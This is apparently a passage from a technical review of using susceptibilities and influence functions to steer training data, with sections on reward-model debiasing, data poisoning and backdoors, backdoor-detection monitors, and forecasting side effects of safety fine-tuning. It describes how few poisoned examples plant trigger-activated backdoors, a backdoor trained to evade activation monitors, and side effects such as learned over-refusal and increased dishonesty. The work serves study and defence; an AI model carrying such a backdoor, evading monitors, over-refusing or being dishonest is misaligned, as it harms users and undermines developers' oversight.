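In *Structural Inference*, Baker and colleagues measured a response matrix for a language model with 3 million weights. The model has two layers of eight *attention heads*, the parts that carry information from one token to another. Each head has its own observable, the increase in training loss when only that head's weights vary. They recorded each observable's response to 20,000 tokens from each of their datasets. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the patterns that account for most of the variation in a table.

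The first pattern separated the starts of words from their ends. It accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the first layer and 99 per cent in the second. The second pattern accounted for only 1.8 and 0.4 per cent, but was more informative. It separated word endings from *induction patterns*, such as the second "cat" in "the cat … the cat", which a model can predict by looking back at the first. Earlier work had identified five heads, known as the *induction circuit*, that make this prediction together. In the second pattern, all five had the opposite sign to the other eleven heads in all four training runs that Baker and colleagues examined.

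Singular values are proportional to the square root of the variance, so the induction pattern's singular value is about a seventh of the largest one in the first layer and a sixteenth in the second. Changing the heads as much along this pattern as along the one with the largest singular value would take weight changes about 7 times as large in the first layer and 16 times as large in the second.

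### Changing the induction circuit

Wang and Murfet used this pattern to choose training data for new models of the same design. When the target is a single pattern in the heads, the pseudo-inverse reweights the tokens along the matching pattern in the data. They multiplied the loss on strong induction tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4, left tokens at the other end of the scale unchanged, and gave the tokens between them intermediate weights. They trained four models with each setting.

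Induction heads hardly formed with a weight of 0, but formed earlier and became stronger with weights of 2 and 4. Models with normal weights typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three. Susceptibilities to induction patterns, measured on the original data, were about ten times smaller in the models with a weight of 0.

As a side effect, removing the induction tokens also changed the heads' responses to numbers, opening brackets and parts of words. The models with normal weights had the lowest loss on the original data, and those with a weight of 0 had the highest.

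These results agree with the predictions, but a simpler explanation would also account for them. A model that never trains on repeated phrases is unlikely to learn to copy them. Wang and Murfet compared training with their weights to normal training, but not to training with weights from a simple rule that picks out repeated pairs of tokens. That comparison would show whether the susceptibilities improve on the simple rule, which matters because measuring them takes about 500 times as much compute as training the model. In a separate experiment, Wang and Murfet shortened long runs of spaces by hand, without using inversion, and the structure that the model had formed around those runs largely disappeared.

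### Choosing between two rules for parentheses

The second experiment in *Patterning* is more demanding because the right data are not obvious beforehand. Small transformers learn to judge whether a string of parentheses is correctly nested. The training data leave out strings that have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but nest them incorrectly, such as "))((". A model can therefore get every training example right with either the Nested rule, which checks the order, or the Equal-Count rule, which only compares the numbers. Testing a model on the omitted strings shows which rule it has learned, because Nested rejects them and Equal-Count accepts them.

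Since both rules fit the training data perfectly, the theory predicts that the posterior favours the one with the lower local learning coefficient (LLC), and so the flatter minimum. Wang and Murfet therefore used the LLCs of the two solutions as observables and aimed to raise one and lower the other. If the two rows of the response matrix are uncorrelated and equally large, the pseudo-inverse weights each string by the difference between its two susceptibilities.

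Wang and Murfet measured 1,024 strings on 30 trained models and compared the three models closest to each rule. Strings that should raise the LLC of Nested were typically correct except for two extra closing parentheses at the end, while those that should raise the LLC of Equal-Count had two more of one parenthesis than of the other. They wrote rules to generate more strings of each kind, rather than using the calculated weights directly, and made two new datasets from the original 200,000 strings. For the first, they replaced 36,600 strings with two copies each of 18,300 "almost nested" ones. For the second, they removed 67,100 strings and added four copies each of 19,000 "almost equal" ones.

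They then trained 100 models on each dataset. The accuracy is the average on the omitted strings, on which Nested would score 1 and Equal-Count would score 0.

| Training data | Predicted shift | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.310 |
| With "almost nested" strings | towards Equal-Count | 0.004 |
| With "almost equal" strings | towards Nested | 0.497 |

Both shifts were in the predicted direction, and on the "almost nested" data all 100 models learned Equal-Count. This degree of control is impressive because both rules classify every added string the same way, so the labels favour neither rule.

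However, the second dataset did not work as the theory predicted. Wang and Murfet measured the LLCs of 15 of the original models on the new data. The "almost nested" strings raised the LLC of Nested models and left Equal-Count models nearly unchanged, as intended. The "almost equal" strings were meant to raise the LLC of Equal-Count models, but they lowered it for all the models, and most for Nested ones. The gap between the two rules still moved in the right direction, so the final prediction came true even though one of the two changes behind it had the wrong sign. Wang and Murfet suggest that the data shift was too large for a linear forecast, which is plausible when a third of the strings change.

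### Removing a style bias from a reward model

Wang and colleagues applied patterning to a much larger network, their reward model with nine billion weights, to reduce its preference for long and heavily formatted replies. They had trained the model, starting from the open language model Gemma 2 9B, on 74,508 pairs from the Skywork preference dataset.

They measured the bias with RM-Bench, which has 1,327 prompts. The correct and incorrect replies to each prompt come in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. The correct reply is more elaborate in *Easy* comparisons, the styles match in *Normal* ones, and the incorrect reply is more elaborate in *Hard* ones. A model that judged only the content would do about equally well on all three. The reward model chose correctly in 87.6 per cent of Easy comparisons but only 42.4 per cent of Hard ones,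 which is worse than guessing.

The first target used three observables, the average losses on the three kinds of comparison. Wang and colleagues set it to (2, −1, −2), meaning a higher loss on Easy and a lower loss on Normal and Hard. They chose to make the model worse on Easy, where a preference for elaborate replies helps. The second target used fifteen observables, the same three losses for each of five kinds of prompt: chat, code, mathematics, dangerous requests that a model should refuse, and harmless but alarming requests that it should answer. For each kind, the second target was to raise the Easy loss, lower the Hard loss by the same amount, and keep the Normal loss fixed.

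Wang and colleagues calculated the weights as

ρ_j = 1 + α(χ†dμ)_j

where α sets the strength of the intervention. They then trained Gemma again on the reweighted pairs, with five seeds for each target. The table gives the average accuracies in per cent. RewardBench 2 is a more general test of reward models with different prompts.

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
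|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Three-observable target | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Fifteen-observable target | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With the first target, Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points and Easy accuracy fell by 14.0, so the overall score hardly changed. With the fifteen-observable target, Hard accuracy rose less, by 10.2 points, but Easy accuracy fell by only 5.6. The RewardBench 2 score fell by 4.3 points with the fifteen-observable target and by 1.4 with the first. The standard errors of the changes on Hard are 1.2 points, so the gains are very unlikely to be due to chance.

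Other methods give some idea of how good this result is. SteerRM suppresses formatting features inside a trained reward model without retraining it. Its largest published gains on Hard are 10.3 points in its main version and 13.2 in a version that, like patterning, uses RM-Bench itself to find the bias. These gains are for different reward models, so the comparison is rough. Collecting more data has worked far better, though patterning has the advantage of needing no new pairs. A reward model trained on a new set of 40 million pairs scored 97.6 on Easy and 93.5 on Hard, which shows that a model can do well on both.

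The averages hide large differences between kinds of prompt. This table gives the changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Prompts | Three observables: Easy | Hard | Fifteen observables: Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | −25.0 | +36.0 | −2.0 | +12.1 |
| Code | +0.2 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +2.1 |
| Mathematics | −11.4 | +13.7 | −17.2 | +22.7 |
| Requests to refuse | −6.3 | +2.9 | −0.9 | +0.8 |
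| Harmless requests to answer | −44.1 | +14.2 | −1.7 | +9.8 |

The three-observable target moved chat a great deal and code not at all. It also caused a serious side effect in the last row.

### Tracing the side effect

After training with the three-observable target, the reward model's Easy accuracy on harmless but alarming-sounding requests fell from 96.3 to 52.2 per cent, little better than guessing. An example is a question about how to kill an enemy in a video game. The correct reply to such a request is a full answer, and the incorrect one is a refusal, which is usually much shorter. A chat model trained against this reward model would probably learn to refuse too often.

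Wang and colleagues found 2,112 training pairs of the same kind, in which the preferred reply was an answer, the other reply was a refusal, and the answer had more than twice as many words. The average weight of these pairs was 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset, and 27 per cent of the weights were negative. Wang and colleagues swapped the labels of the pairs with negative weights, so the reweighted data trained the model to prefer the refusal in nearly 600 cases.

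Length accounted for about 60 per cent of the reduction. Pairs whose preferred reply was longer by the same amount, but whose other reply was not a refusal, had an average weight of 0.56. The rest of the reduction was specific to refusals.

To test the explanation, Wang and colleagues reset the weights of the 2,112 pairs to 1 and trained five more models. Easy accuracy on these requests fell by 13.3 points instead of 44.1, and Normal accuracy by 4.5 instead of 16.8. Overall accuracy on Hard rose by 14.6 points, slightly more than before, and the loss on RewardBench 2 stayed at 1.4 points. Under 3 per cent of the training pairs had caused about 70 per cent of the fall in Easy accuracy, and resetting their weights did not weaken the debiasing.

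This is good evidence that the weights can help a developer find the cause of a side effect. But the company wants to know about side effects before training, and Wang and colleagues explained this one afterwards. They could have used the susceptibilities to make a forecast. Multiplying the fifteen-row response matrix by the weights from the three-observable target gives a predicted change for each of the fifteen losses, including the Easy loss on harmless requests. Comparing these predictions with the measured changes would have tested the method on outcomes the target did not specify, but they do not report this comparison.

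The fifteen-observable target largely avoided the problem because it separately limited the rise in Easy loss on harmless requests. But it also changed the weights more. Their standard deviation was 0.92 instead of 0.56, and 18.1 per cent of them were negative instead of 5.3 per cent. Some of this comes from the higher strength, α = 350 instead of 250. Some may come from small singular values, since fifteen observables are more likely than three to have nearly redundant combinations. Noise in those combinations could explain part of the larger loss on RewardBench 2. Wang and colleagues used the pseudo-inverse without ridge regularisation and did not test whether adding it would help.

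### Would a simple length penalty work as well?

Anyone who knows that a reward model prefers long replies could reduce the weight of pairs in which the preferred reply is longer, without measuring any susceptibilities. The patterning weights from the three-observable target correlate only weakly (−0.23) with the difference in word count between a pair's two replies. As a control, Wang and colleagues trained one model with weights based only on this difference.

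The model's Easy accuracy fell from 87.6 to 46.3 per cent and its Hard accuracy rose from 42.0 to 72.0 per cent, so it had acquired a bias towards short replies. It also lost 9.4 points on RewardBench 2, compared with 1.5 for a patterned model in the same set of runs.

The control's length penalty was much stronger than necessary, though. Wang and colleagues reduced a pair's weight by about 2.5 for each standard deviation by which the preferred reply was longer than usual. A pair one standard deviation above the average would get a weight of about −1.5, which swaps its labels and counts it about 1.5 times as much as a normal pair. They left pairs beyond one standard deviation unchanged, but the weights of the other pairs still varied far more than patterning's. A penalty a few times weaker might have raised Hard accuracy by 14 points with drawbacks similar to patterning's. Wang and colleagues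 acknowledge that a search over strengths could find a better trade-off. Until someone does that search, the control rules out only a crude length penalty.

### Using the weights on other models

Wang and colleagues also used the weights calculated on Gemma 2 9B to train three other models, without measuring new susceptibilities. They again used five seeds. The table gives each model's change in accuracy from its baseline, in percentage points. RB2 stands for RewardBench 2.

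| Model | Three observables: Easy | Hard | RB2 | Fifteen observables: Easy | Hard | RB2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | −17.7 | +16.0 | −3.2 | −9.3 | +8.3 | −6.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −14.0 | +14.2 | −1.4 | −5.6 | +10.2 | −4.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | −16.0 | +13.6 | −2.2 | −1.1 | +6.7 | −4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.1 | +2.8 | −0.6 | −3.9 | +1.9 | −4.8 |

The weights worked about as well on the other two Gemma models as on the one that produced them. A developer could therefore measure a small model and use the weights on a larger one from the same family, which would save a lot of computation. On Llama, the gains on Hard were less than two standard errors from zero, but the side effect carried over, and the fifteen-observable weights lowered Llama's RewardBench 2 score by 4.8 points.

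The success within the Gemma family is somewhat surprising, because the theory describes only the neighbourhood of one set of weights. This success suggests that the measurements captured something about the data that holds across related models. It is therefore more plausible that susceptibilities from one version of the company's chat model would still be useful for the next.

### The direction and size of the predicted changes

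To first order, the reward model's observables should change by αβ × dμ. With β at about 0.004, αβ was about 1.0 for the three-observable target and 1.4 for the other. The forecast for the three-observable target was therefore that the Hard loss would fall by 2. That is unrealistic, because a loss cannot go below zero and a model that gave every pair even odds would have a loss of only 0.69, so Wang and colleagues use the linear theory only to predict the direction of the change.

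Swapping labels made the training differ further from the theory. With a true negative weight, the model could lower its loss without limit by getting the pair more and more wrong. Swapping the labels avoids this, but it multiplies the gradient by e^f, where f is the model's score for the originally preferred reply minus its score for the other. The swap therefore pushes the model about seven times as hard as the calculated weight would when f = 2, and about a seventh as hard when f = −2. Wang and colleagues describe the swap as a heuristic and are still looking for a better treatment.

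Easy accuracy fell and Hard accuracy rose with both targets in all four models, which supports the predicted direction for the two losses that matter most. The evidence is less favourable for the third observable, Normal loss. The first target included a lower Normal loss, but Normal accuracy fell by 1.5 points, with a standard error of 0.4. This is neither a success nor a clear failure, because accuracy and loss can move differently.

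Nobody has tested the predicted sizes, because the published results are accuracies and the forecasts are losses. The accuracies give some reason to doubt them. Wang and colleagues also report results for a weaker intervention with the target (4, −1, −2) and α = 100. According to the linear theory, the main intervention should have changed the Hard loss 2.5 times as much as the weaker one did, and the Easy loss 1.25 times as much. The changes in accuracy were 1.5 times as large on Hard and 2.1 times as large on Easy. In the fifteen-observable target, the requested change was twice as large for code as for mathematics, but Hard accuracy rose by only 2.1 points on code, compared with 22.7 on mathematics.

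Wang and colleagues tried a range of targets and strengths and selected those that did well on RM-Bench, which also supplied the losses that defined the targets and the accuracies that measured success. The gains on Hard therefore partly reflect tuning the training data to a known benchmark. RewardBench 2 has independent prompts, but Wang and colleagues also consulted it when choosing the settings, and both targets lowered scores on it. The lower scores do not show that the debiasing failed, because RewardBench 2 measures general quality rather than style bias. A better check would be to calculate the weights from half of the RM-Bench prompts and test the retrained model on the other half.

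Wang and colleagues measured susceptibilities around the finished reward model, but they started retraining from the original Gemma. The company would instead continue training from the weights it had measured, which is closer to what the theory describes. A test of the predicted size of the changes could also start from the measured weights, with a much weaker intervention. At α = 25, the three-observable target requires changes of only 0.2 in the Easy and Hard losses, and few, if any, of the data weights would be negative.

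## Poisoned training data

Data poisoning is the deliberate insertion of harmful examples into a training set. The attacker often wants to create a *backdoor*, a behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a particular *trigger*, such as an unusual phrase. Suppose someone has slipped a few conversations into the company's transcripts, and in each one a customer uses a code phrase, makes a dangerous request and gets full help. The fine-tuned model might still refuse dangerous requests except when the phrase appears.

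A forecast for the whole dataset would probably not reveal a few poisoned examples. If 5 of the 5,000 transcripts are poisoned and each has a susceptibility of 0.375, fifty times the average of 0.0075, they raise that average by only 5 per cent. The poisoned transcripts would stand out in the table of per-example susceptibilities, if the observable responds to them at all. Better per-example predictions could also help attackers. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) studies the selection of poisoned examples by their predicted effect.

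### The predicted effect of a few examples

Adding k poisoned examples raises the weight of each from 0 to 1. By the formula for a finite dataset, the average of an observable φ then changes by about

−βk Cov[φ, ℓ_poison]

where ℓ_poison is the average loss on the poisoned examples. In a *regular* model, whose loss curves upwards in every direction around its minimum, the covariance is about g_φᵀH⁻¹g_poison/(nβ) once n is large. Substituting this gives a change of

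−(k/n) × g_φᵀH⁻¹g_poison

The effect therefore depends on the poisoned fraction of the data, k/n, because every clean example adds curvature that holds the weights in place. Kreer and colleagues note that the Hessian of the summed loss grows in proportion to n, but they don't state the rule for poison, which is deduced from the theory. By this rule, 250 poisoned documents would have a twentieth as much effect in a corpus of 20 million documents as in a corpus of one million.

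### A near-constant number of documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents an attack needs barely changes with the size of the model or its training set. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. In the main runs, each model received about 20 tokens of text per weight, so the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice that amount per weight. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random into each corpus and used three seeds for each setup, which made 72 runs in all. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish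 after a trigger, which is harmless and easy to measure.

They measured success by the rise in perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) of the text the model generated after the trigger. A rise above 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded. With 250 or 500 documents the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest.

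If the gradients and curvatures were the same in both models, the fraction rule would predict an effect about 22 times smaller in the largest model. They surely differ, so the comparison across sizes is not a clean test of the rule. The runs that varied the amount of clean text at a fixed model size are a better test, and in them a fourfold increase made little difference. The failure with 100 documents does not contradict a linear response, because a loss can change steadily while the generated text stays normal up to some point and then changes abruptly.

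Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the attack's success rate. They found similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) later supported this finding with 161 fine-tuning runs in which the number of poisoned examples, not their share, determined whether a backdoor formed. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on the random seed. Four runs with almost identical final training losses had backdoor success rates from 23 to 99.7 per cent, so a developer could have learned little about any one model even from a correct forecast of the average. For models trained on images and captions, *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025)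 also reports results consistent with a dependence on the number of poisoned examples.

The strength of a backdoor also depends on the size of the model. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of three sizes on the same amount of text, with the same amount of poison. After further training on clean data, the backdoor was much stronger in the larger models. For one trigger, at least one of 32 attempts succeeded on 13 per cent of test prompts in the smallest model and on 93 per cent in the largest. In the experiments of Souly and colleagues, however, backdoors from pretraining did not survive later clean fine-tuning.

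### Which assumption fails

The fraction rule assumes that training reaches equilibrium. The earlier calculation for a run of limited length gives a different answer in flat directions. With a poisoned share h = k/n, the weights move along a direction of curvature λ by −hs(1 − e^(−λt))/λ, where s is the slope of the loss difference. In a single pass over n examples, with batch size m and learning rate η, the training time is t = ηn/m. If λt is small, the movement is

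−(k/n) × s × ηn/m = −kηs/m

Here n cancels, so only the number of poisoned examples matters. Each one moves the weights once, and the clean examples do not move them back. Backdoors may often fit this case. Clean documents hardly ever contain the trigger, so the clean loss should be nearly flat in directions that change only the response to it. A linear forecast could then predict a near-constant number of poisoned examples if it used the right training time or, equivalently, a local posterior with γ = nβ/t. This is also a deduction, and it leaves out the effects of model size and of optimisers such as Adam.

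There is some evidence that backdoors use flat directions. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) planted a backdoor in an image classifier with about 12,500 weights, small enough to compute the whole Hessian. The 208 steepest directions accounted for 90 per cent of the squared gradient for clean images, but it took 1,605 directions to account for the same share for images with the trigger.

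An irregular minimum also weakens the dependence on n, even at full equilibrium. In the one-weight model with L = w⁴, the posterior variance is proportional to 1/√n instead of 1/n. The table shows the effect that 22 times as much clean data would have in each case, with β = 1.

| Shape of the clean loss | Length of training | Effect of k poisoned examples grows as | With 22 times the clean data |
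|---|---|---|---|
| Well-rounded | To equilibrium | k/n | 22 times smaller |
| L = w⁴ | To equilibrium | k/√n | 4.7 times smaller |
| Flat | One pass | k | Unchanged |

Real networks may not follow any of these simple laws, because the posterior can also reorganise as it tightens. This happened in the small models Plummer sampled.

An experiment on training order suggests that equilibrium is the assumption most clearly wrong. Souly and colleagues trained three checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, taken 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches into its training, on batches of poisoned text at the same learning rate. All three acquired the backdoor, a switch from English to German, after about four batches, although a posterior based on four times as much data should be four times as hard to move.

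Further clean training weakened this backdoor slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. A wide range of curvatures would produce this pattern, because the weights return quickly along steep directions and slowly along flat ones. Putting more poisoned examples in each batch made each example less effective, which none of the formulas above predicts. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data to learn the backdoor.

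The response may also be too large for a linear theory. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) solves a simple classification problem exactly and compares a linear classifier with one that can learn a new feature to detect the trigger. When the poisoned share falls a hundredfold, the linear classifier needs a trigger ten times as strong for the same success rate, while the feature-learning classifier needs one only about three times as strong. Seddik and Seddik conclude that audits based on linear approximations can underestimate the danger. Their model does not reproduce a constant number of poisoned examples, since even the feature-learning classifier needs a stronger trigger as the share falls. It also describes a fully trained classifier, so it cannot test the explanation based on training time.

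### When clean data strengthen the poison

In a linear forecast, the effects of different examples add up. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found an exception. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 examples in which a user named Michael asked for a bird and received an archaic name. The model adopted a nineteenth-century persona in 8.1 per cent of its replies to Michael. When they added 20,000 examples in which other users received modern bird names, the figure rose to 71.9 per cent for Michael and stayed low for other users.

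Their explanation is a ridge regression with one coefficient for the task and one for the trigger. In the poisoned examples, task and trigger always occur together, and the penalty on large coefficients makes it cheaper to attribute the behaviour to the task. The clean examples contain the task without the behaviour, which leaves the trigger as the better explanation. If the clean and poisoned tasks match exactly, the trigger alone produces this share of the behaviour:

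1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and a and c are the penalties on the task and trigger coefficients. Clarke and colleagues use a = 50 and c = 1,500 as an illustration. With these values, 5,000 poisoned examples produce 3 per cent of the behaviour on their own and 76 per cent alongside 100,000 clean examples.

A linear forecast made at the original weights would be n_p/c, or 333 per cent, in both cases. Clean examples do not affect it because the original model already fits them, so their gradients are zero. With only 5 poisoned examples, the forecast is 0.33 per cent, and the true share is 0.30 per cent without clean data and 0.33 per cent with it. The regression's loss is quadratic and training reaches its minimum, so the linear forecast fails for 5,000 poisoned examples only because they change the curvature so much.

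The interaction between poisoned and clean data first appears in the second-order term of the expansion, as β²n_p n_c κ₃(φ, ℓ_poison, ℓ_clean). As before, this term is more useful as a warning than as a correction, because the expansion would not converge for a change this large.

The choice of optimiser can also affect whether a model acquires a backdoor. In a related experiment on Gemma 3 4B, Clarke and colleagues got a backdoor with AdamW but not with plain SGD. A posterior depends only on the loss and the prior, so it cannot predict this difference.

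### Observables for an unknown trigger

The company's original observable, the loss on refusals of ordinary dangerous requests, would miss the code phrase, because a model with a backdoor can go on refusing those requests, as the poisoned Llama models did. A forecast of no change would then be correct but would not make the company any safer. To detect the backdoor, the company has to include requests with the trigger in the observable, and it doesn't know the trigger.

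Even the right observable may be of little use before training. The code phrase has no special meaning to the original model, so as the weights vary, the loss on refusals with the phrase will rise and fall almost exactly as the loss on refusals without it does. Suppose the fine-tuning data contain equal numbers of poisoned examples and ordinary refusals, as in the Llama experiment. To first order, the poisoned examples raise both refusal losses and the ordinary refusals lower both. If these effects cancel, the method predicts no change, even though the real model learns to distinguish requests with the phrase from requests without it. The difference between the two losses would isolate the effect of the trigger, but it may vary so little across the local posterior that sampling error hides it.

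Because the suspect transcripts contain the trigger, the company could also pick out the customer messages that its current model refuses and use the loss on those refusals as the observable. But it would be simpler to search for conversations in which the human agent complied and the model would have refused, and this search requires no sampling.

Covariances could be useful where the training text looks harmless. Clarke and colleagues trained a model partly on lists of numbers, some of them written by a copy of the model that had been told to answer in German. The lists contained no German words, but the trained model answered in German when the user was called Michael. To forecast this, a developer would have had to guess both the trigger and the behaviour.

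### Detecting a backdoor after training

Anyone who wants to use a backdoor has to give the model the trigger. A monitor that examines each input to the finished model therefore doesn't need to know the trigger in advance. Lyons Keenan and colleagues built such a monitor from Bayesian influence functions. It works in four steps:

1. Collect a small trusted set of examples on which the model behaves normally.
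2. Sample weights from the local posterior around the trained weights, and record the losses on the trusted examples.
3. For each new input, treat the model's own output as the correct answer and record its loss at the sampled weights.
4. Average the correlations between this loss and the trusted losses, and flag the input if the average is low.

Losses on ordinary and trusted outputs should fluctuate together, because both kinds of output depend on much the same parts of the network. If a trigger caused an output, its loss should depend more on other weights and fluctuate separately.

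Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested this on 25 combinations of attack and image dataset from BackdoorBench, a public collection of poisoned classifiers. Their score is higher when the attack succeeds less often and lower when the defence reduces accuracy on clean images. Doing nothing scores 0.5, and a perfect defence scores at most 1. With 5 per cent of the training data poisoned, their best version that examines one input at a time averaged 0.93, against 0.83 for the best of seven existing defences. A version that examined all the test inputs together reached 0.97. The scores for detectors, including theirs, are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the threshold that gave each detector its best score.

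When 0.1 per cent of the training data was poisoned, the scores were 0.63 for single inputs and 0.70 for inputs taken together, against 0.59 for the best existing defence. Part of the drop may come from weaker backdoors, since no defence can greatly reduce an attack that seldom works. Still, the company is worried about this case, where only a few examples in a large dataset are poisoned.

The results for language models were much stronger. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a random triggered input is scored as more suspicious than a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance. All four baselines use the model's internal activations.

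| Model and backdoor | Best baseline | Bayesian influence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, fixed phrase, 1,024 training examples | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2 2B, fixed phrase, 4,096 training examples | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fixed phrase, 4,096 training examples | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2 2B, trigger inferred from context | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Gemma 2 2B, trained to hide from activation monitors | 0.910 | 1.000 |

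The advantage over the baselines is largest when the trigger is subtle or when the baselines are tested on it early in training. The comparison is less fair for the hidden backdoor, because it was trained to evade monitors of activations, not of loss correlations.

Good detection is only weak evidence that forecasting works. The monitor measures a model that has already learned to respond to the trigger, while a forecast has to start from a model that hasn't. The monitor also uses correlations, so it can work well even if the covariances are the wrong size.

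The monitor needs a trusted set, and it takes more compute than the baselines because it evaluates every input at many sampled weights. False alarms could be a larger practical problem. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest, as one option, a threshold that flags 5 per cent of trusted inputs. At that threshold, a service with 100,000 normal requests a day would have about 5,000 false alarms to check daily. They propose first running an activation monitor that takes little compute and using theirs only to confirm its alarms.

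Once the company has caught a real triggered input, it can use the loss on that input as the observable it lacked before training. It could measure the covariance between that loss and the loss on each transcript, then inspect the transcripts with the largest covariances, much as Wang and colleagues traced their reward model's side effect to a small group of training pairs.

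## Safety fine-tuning and unintended changes in behaviour

Safety fine-tuning is further training meant to make a model refuse dangerous requests or otherwise behave better. The company might use it to restore refusals that its transcripts had weakened. But the model may also start refusing harmless requests, as the debiased reward model would probably have taught it to, or become less truthful or less capable. Ordinary-looking data can also do harm. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* mentions that a dataset of business skills used to train Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 turned out, after deployment, to have made the model more dishonest.

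### Building the forecast

For a forecast of safety fine-tuning, the safety data become the probe distribution q′. The company's set might contain dangerous requests with refusals and harmless requests with full answers. The company also needs observables for the behaviour it wants to change and the behaviour it wants to keep. Each can be the loss on a good reply minus the loss on a bad reply to the same prompt:

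| Behaviour | Good reply | Bad reply |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Refusal of a dangerous request | Full answer |
| Over-refusal | Full answer to a harmless request that sounds dangerous | Refusal |
| Honesty | True answer, or an admission of not knowing | False answer |
| Capability | Correct solution to a problem | Wrong solution |

A rise in any of the four is undesirable, and one set of sampled weights is enough to forecast them all. *Patterning* also breaks susceptibilities down by token. The company could use this breakdown to check whether a predicted rise in over-refusal comes from stock phrases such as "I can't help with that" or from the rest of the safety replies.

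The prompts used for the observables must not appear in the safety data. Otherwise, the forecast would mostly confirm that training on a reply makes that reply more likely.

Choosing the original data is harder. A chat model usually goes through several rounds of training, often including reinforcement learning, so its weights may not be near a minimum of the loss on any single dataset. A company that starts from somebody else's open model may not have the original data. It would have to sample with a substitute, such as a public set of chat examples, and the covariances would depend on that choice.

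Nobody has published a test of such a forecast on a safety-tuned language model. The reward-model experiment measured susceptibilities on refusal prompts, but it changed the data to remove a style bias and did not forecast the side effect.

### From a loss to a rate of behaviour

Even with a perfect forecast of these losses, the company could not work out how often its model will refuse. A loss measures the probability of one fixed text, while the refusal rate is the total probability of every text that counts as a refusal. The loss on a recorded refusal can rise only because the model words its refusals differently after fine-tuning.

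In the company's example, adding 1 per cent transcripts raised the average refusal loss by 0.0075. Suppose this is an average per token and each refusal has 20 tokens, so the total loss on a refusal rises by 0.15. Suppose also that the first token determines whether the model refuses, that later tokens affect only the wording, and that the model starts with a 95 per cent chance of refusing. The refusal rate then drops to 82 per cent if the whole increase is on the first token, but stays at 95 per cent if it is all on the later tokens.

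Subtracting the loss on a compliant answer from the loss on a refusal removes changes that affect both replies equally, but the difference d still isn't proportional to the refusal rate. If these were the only two replies, and d were the difference between their total losses, the model would refuse with probability 1/(1 + e^d). Raising d by 1 would then lower the refusal rate from 95 to 88 per cent if d started at −3, and from 50 to 27 per cent if it started at 0. The effect of a rise in the average d therefore depends on how many requests are borderline, with d near zero. If the model always gives its more probable reply, its reply changes only when d crosses zero.

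The company could also use the refusal rate itself as the observable, because a covariance needs only the observable's value at each sampled setting of the weights. Lyons Keenan and colleagues write the Bayesian influence function for any observable. A classical influence function needs the observable's gradient, and a rate counted from generated replies has no usable gradient. However, the measured rate is noisy. With one reply to each of 300 requests, a refusal rate of 95 per cent has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. If the true rate varies by only half a point between samples, the company would need about seven times as many draws as it would without this noise.

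Counting replies also fails when the behaviour is rare. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* notes that developers might test a model on thousands of examples, but a deployed model handles far more. A model that complies with one dangerous request in 100,000 has a 97 per cent chance of showing no failures in a test of 3,000. If no sampled setting produces a failure, the count never varies and the covariance is zero. A loss still varies, so it can give an early signal that a count would miss.

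Some evidence suggests that differences in log-probability are a useful guide to behaviour. One method in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* trains a language model to write fine-tuning data that cause a chosen behaviour. The method scores each example by how much one training step on it would raise the log-probability of replies that show the behaviour, compared with neutral replies. This is the first-order response for a very short run. Models fine-tuned on the resulting datasets showed the behaviour in their own replies. But the researchers kept only the datasets that passed this check, so the results do not show how often the first-order estimate is wrong.

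### Rewriting influential examples

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, came closest to testing a forecast of this kind. They mainly studied abstention, where a model declines to answer a question it cannot answer reliably. They trained four open models with 1 to 7 billion weights on instruction data. Their observable was the average log-likelihood of abstaining replies to 300 questions, most of which had no known answer or rested on a false premise.

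They scored the training examples with EK-FAC and selected the top 2.5 per cent, which should strengthen abstention, and the bottom 2.5 per cent, which should weaken it. They then retrained each base model after deleting the selected examples, counting them twice or rewriting their replies. *Aligned* rewriting replaced a reply with an abstention, and *opposed* rewriting replaced it with a direct answer. The order of the training data stayed the same in every run.

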